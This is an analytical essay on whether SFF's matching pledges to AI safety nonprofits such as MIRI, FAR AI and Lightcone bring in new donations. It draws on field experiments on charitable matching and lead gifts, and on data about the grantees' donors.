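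SFF's records can't show whether the matches bring in new money or donors, because gifts promised before the announcement and gifts from donors who had never heard of the match also qualify. An organization could claim its whole pledge with money it would have received anyway, and its paperwork would look the same as that of a group whose donors all gave because of the match. Asking donors about their motives would help a little, but people who want their gifts matched have a reason to say that the match mattered.

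FAR AI, a nonprofit that researches the safety of advanced AI systems, is a good test case. To claim its $719,000 pledge, it had to raise about $2.9 million by September 30, 2026. In January 2026 it announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than ten times that amount in commitments during 2025. It lists only institutions as its main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the AI Safety Fund and SFF itself.

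Less than a tenth of that money would have been enough to fill the pledge, if it came from eligible funders and arrived in time. It isn't known whether FAR AI claimed the match. Some of the money may have arrived too early or be due too late to count, and FAR AI may have excluded its regular funders when it applied. But if it did use these commitments to claim the match, the pledge probably caused few of them. Some of the funders may have decided before SFF announced it. A foundation considering a grant of several million dollars also has more important things to consider than an extra 25 cents on the dollar, capped here at $719,000.

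One reply is that SFF also wants to defer to other donors, which doesn't require the match to cause any gifts. Tallinn can learn something from a foundation's decision to commit millions of dollars to FAR AI even if the match didn't influence it.

This is a fair defense of paying the match, but it is weaker when an organization is almost certain to raise the money. Tallinn then learns little from the condition, and the Recommenders could have looked at the organization's other funding instead. Deference also doesn't justify the leverage multiplier, which raises an applicant's score as though the pledge had brought in the outside money.

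### What experiments on matching have found

Economists have tested matching by sending different appeals to randomly chosen groups. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Karlan and List worked with an American civil liberties charity that wrote to 50,083 past donors in August 2005. A third got an ordinary letter. The others got the same letter with an offer from a fellow member to match their gifts at 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1.

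The match offer raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%, and the amount given per letter, excluding the match, from 81 cents to 97 cents, an increase of 19%. Match rates above 1:1 did no better than 1:1. It also made no difference whether the letter capped the match at $25,000, $50,000 or $100,000, or gave no cap.

An increase of 19% means that about 16 cents of each dollar given in response to the match letters would not have come without the match. If MIRI's donors had behaved the same way, the match would have caused about $290,000 of their $1.8 million. At 1x, SFF's formula would credit a fully claimed pledge of $1.6 million with $1.6 million in outside donations.

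However, people who got the ordinary letter didn't hear about a large donor at all. The match letter told them about a better deal and also that somebody with money believed in the charity. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, separated the two effects. In June 2006, the Bavarian State Opera asked its customers to support a project for disadvantaged children. About 14,000 of them received one of four letters:

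| Letter | Average gift | Average amount the project received per gift, with match |
|---|---|---|
| No large donor mentioned | €74.30 | €74.30 |
| Large donor has given €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| Large donor will add 50% to each gift, up to €60,000 | €101 | €151 |
| Large donor will double each gift, up to €60,000 | €92.30 | €185 |

Announcing the €60,000 as a gift already made (a "lead gift") worked best. The average gift was 30% lower when the same donor instead offered to double each gift. The share of people who gave did not differ significantly between the lead-gift letter and the match letters. Huck and Rasul conclude that a charity free to choose should announce the lead gift rather than use it as a match. If the large donor will give only through a match, the charity should still accept.

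This comparison is more useful for SFF because a standard grant can also serve as a lead gift. MIRI could have told its supporters that Tallinn had given $1.6 million and that it needed another $4.4 million. SFF and Tallinn can choose to give a standard grant instead of a pledge, but the grantee can't make that choice once SFF has offered a pledge.

Other experiments are less favorable to lead gifts. *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions* (Epperson and Reif, 2019) reviewed the literature and found that matches usually raise donors' own giving, or at least don't lower it, compared with appeals that mention no large donor. The results are mixed when matches are compared with an announced lead gift: two field experiments found no significant difference in how much donors gave overall, and another estimated that a 1:1 match raised giving by 2.4%. So there is decent evidence that a match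 brings in more from donors than an ordinary appeal, but not much evidence that it brings in more than an announced lead gift.

A newer analysis, *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), pools 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. It measures how the total a charity receives, including any match, responds to the price of giving, which is the amount a donor must pay for the charity to receive one dollar. A 1:1 match cuts this price from $1 to 50 cents. The analysis estimates an average elasticity of −2.44 for matches.

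Most of that effect is the match itself. When a paper reports no elasticity, Clochard and colleagues use a formula under which a 1:1 match that left donors' own gifts unchanged would have an elasticity of −2, because the total would double while the price of giving fell by half. An elasticity of −2.44 would mean that donors gave about 11% more of their own money. A simple average of their estimates for donors' own gifts implies an increase of about 31%. Karlan and List's 19% falls between the two. Clochard and colleagues also found some evidence of publication bias, and correcting for it makes the estimated response smaller.

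### Do these results apply to SFF's donors?

These experiments' results apply best to small donors offered a 1x match. The average gift in Karlan and List's experiment was about $45, and they excluded anyone who had previously given more than $1,000. Even within that group, the match worked better on people whose largest past gift was below $35. MIRI's donors gave about $5,000 each on average. None of these experiments tested a foundation that spends months deciding on a grant.

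Donors' income may also affect how they respond to a match. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck's summary of his own research, reports that matching raised giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan. It attributes the increase to poorer donors' greater sensitivity to price. If so, wealthy donors should respond less. But some donors to AI safety groups think hard about what their money changes, and they might respond more strongly to a match they believe is real.

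The evidence on low rates is inconsistent. In one field experiment reviewed by Epperson and Reif, a 0.25x match raised donors' giving by 39% but didn't significantly raise the share who gave. In another, neither 0.1x nor 1x had a significant effect. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) found that matches tended to encourage a charity's active donors but had no effect on lapsed donors, or even put them off. A rate below 1:1 could also reduce giving when the letter illustrated it with a high example gift of $75. These results are a reason for caution about the four 0.25x pledges, which account for more than half of what grantees needed to raise. No field experiment in Epperson and Reif's review found that going above 1x increased giving overall, so a 3x pledge probably makes the matching money easier to claim without making donors more generous.

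A match can also bring forward a gift that the donor would have made next year. Meier studied this in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, which offered university students in Zurich matches of 25% and 50%. According to Karlan and List's summary, students who had been offered a match later gave less than the control group.

The money may also come from another charity. Twenty-nine organizations, most of them working on AI, were advertising matches or could have done so at about the same time. If a donor moves $10,000 from an unmatched AI safety group to a matched one, the matched group gains an additional donation without any gain to the field. These experiments mostly covered one charity at a time, so they would not detect such a shift.

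### Did MIRI's fundraiser widen its donor base?

MIRI is the only recipient found to have published figures on new and returning donors. It estimates that about 350 people gave in December 2025. Of these, it counts 195 as new donors, who gave 38% of the money, and 155 as returning donors, who gave 62%. That works out to roughly $685,000 from new donors and $1.12 million from returning donors, or an average of about $3,500 and $7,200 per person.

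MIRI's fundraiser brought in 195 new donors, a good result for an organization that hadn't held one in six years. They may keep giving, since Epperson and Reif cite evidence that past donors are more likely to give than people who have never donated to the charity. But it is hard to credit the match with all of them, because MIRI had turned toward the public since its last fundraiser, and many of these people might have responded to any appeal. The new donors also gave less than half of what the match required, so they could not have claimed it alone.

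Including the two large gifts of early 2026, donors other than Tallinn gave MIRI about $14.7 million that winter. Dustin Moskovitz and the anonymous donor provided 88% of that, and the 195 new donors from December provided less than 5%. MIRI now depends much less on Tallinn, but mostly because two other very rich people made large gifts.

The match might have helped indirectly. The anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete MIRI's fundraising goal, so the fundraiser seems to have prompted that gift, or at least set its size. The program deserves some credit for the gift if MIRI wouldn't have held a fundraiser without the pledge, but MIRI doesn't say whether it would have.

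Lightcone had fewer donors, who gave more each. Its counter showed 69 supporters, who gave an average of about $21,000. FAR AI's main supporters are a handful of institutions. None of this shows whether new donors give again, which would be the best sign that a fundraiser had made an organization more independent. Repeat gifts in a second matched year might not show that either, because donors could be returning for the match.

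### What the matches cost the grantees

Fundraising takes time that could go to the organization's work. Before the two large gifts arrived, MIRI expected to spend a lot of time on fundraising in 2026 because it had fallen short of its goal. A matched fundraiser also adds paperwork. This is a nuisance for a staff of fifty, but it could keep a team of two researchers from doing research for several weeks.

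SFF could answer that grantees need to learn to raise money anyway, and that a few weeks are worth spending to avoid depending on one man. This argument is more convincing for an organization that plans to operate for ten years than for a researcher who needs one year's salary.

Uncertain income can also harm a group whose fundraiser succeeds. A week before its deadline, MIRI still needed more than $1 million in donations to claim the full match, so it couldn't sensibly have promised anyone a job that depended on that money. A group whose fundraiser fails may also find it harder to get SFF funding in the next round. The SFF worker thought a lack of donor interest would make SFF somewhat less enthusiastic about funding MIRI in future, though it was unclear by how much.

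The program is voluntary. Applicants can protect themselves by asking for a larger standard grant first, but they then give up some of the extra weight, so the groups that most need certainty get the least help from the program.

Matching also favors organizations that already have an audience. MIRI had 155 past donors willing to give again, and Lightcone runs a website that many potential donors read. A new group in a country with few wealthy donors might do equally good work but have nobody to ask for donations. In many of the experiments, the charity wrote to past donors or regular customers, so the results are little evidence that matching would help such a group.

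SFF's rules let such a group look for one foundation instead of a hundred individuals, or choose a high rate, as the Flourishing Future Foundation did at 3x. But a high rate earns less extra weight, and a new group may find it no easier to persuade a foundation than to find a hundred donors. If the group declines the match, it competes without the boost. A group with a mailing list can get that boost by promising to raise money it might have raised anyway.
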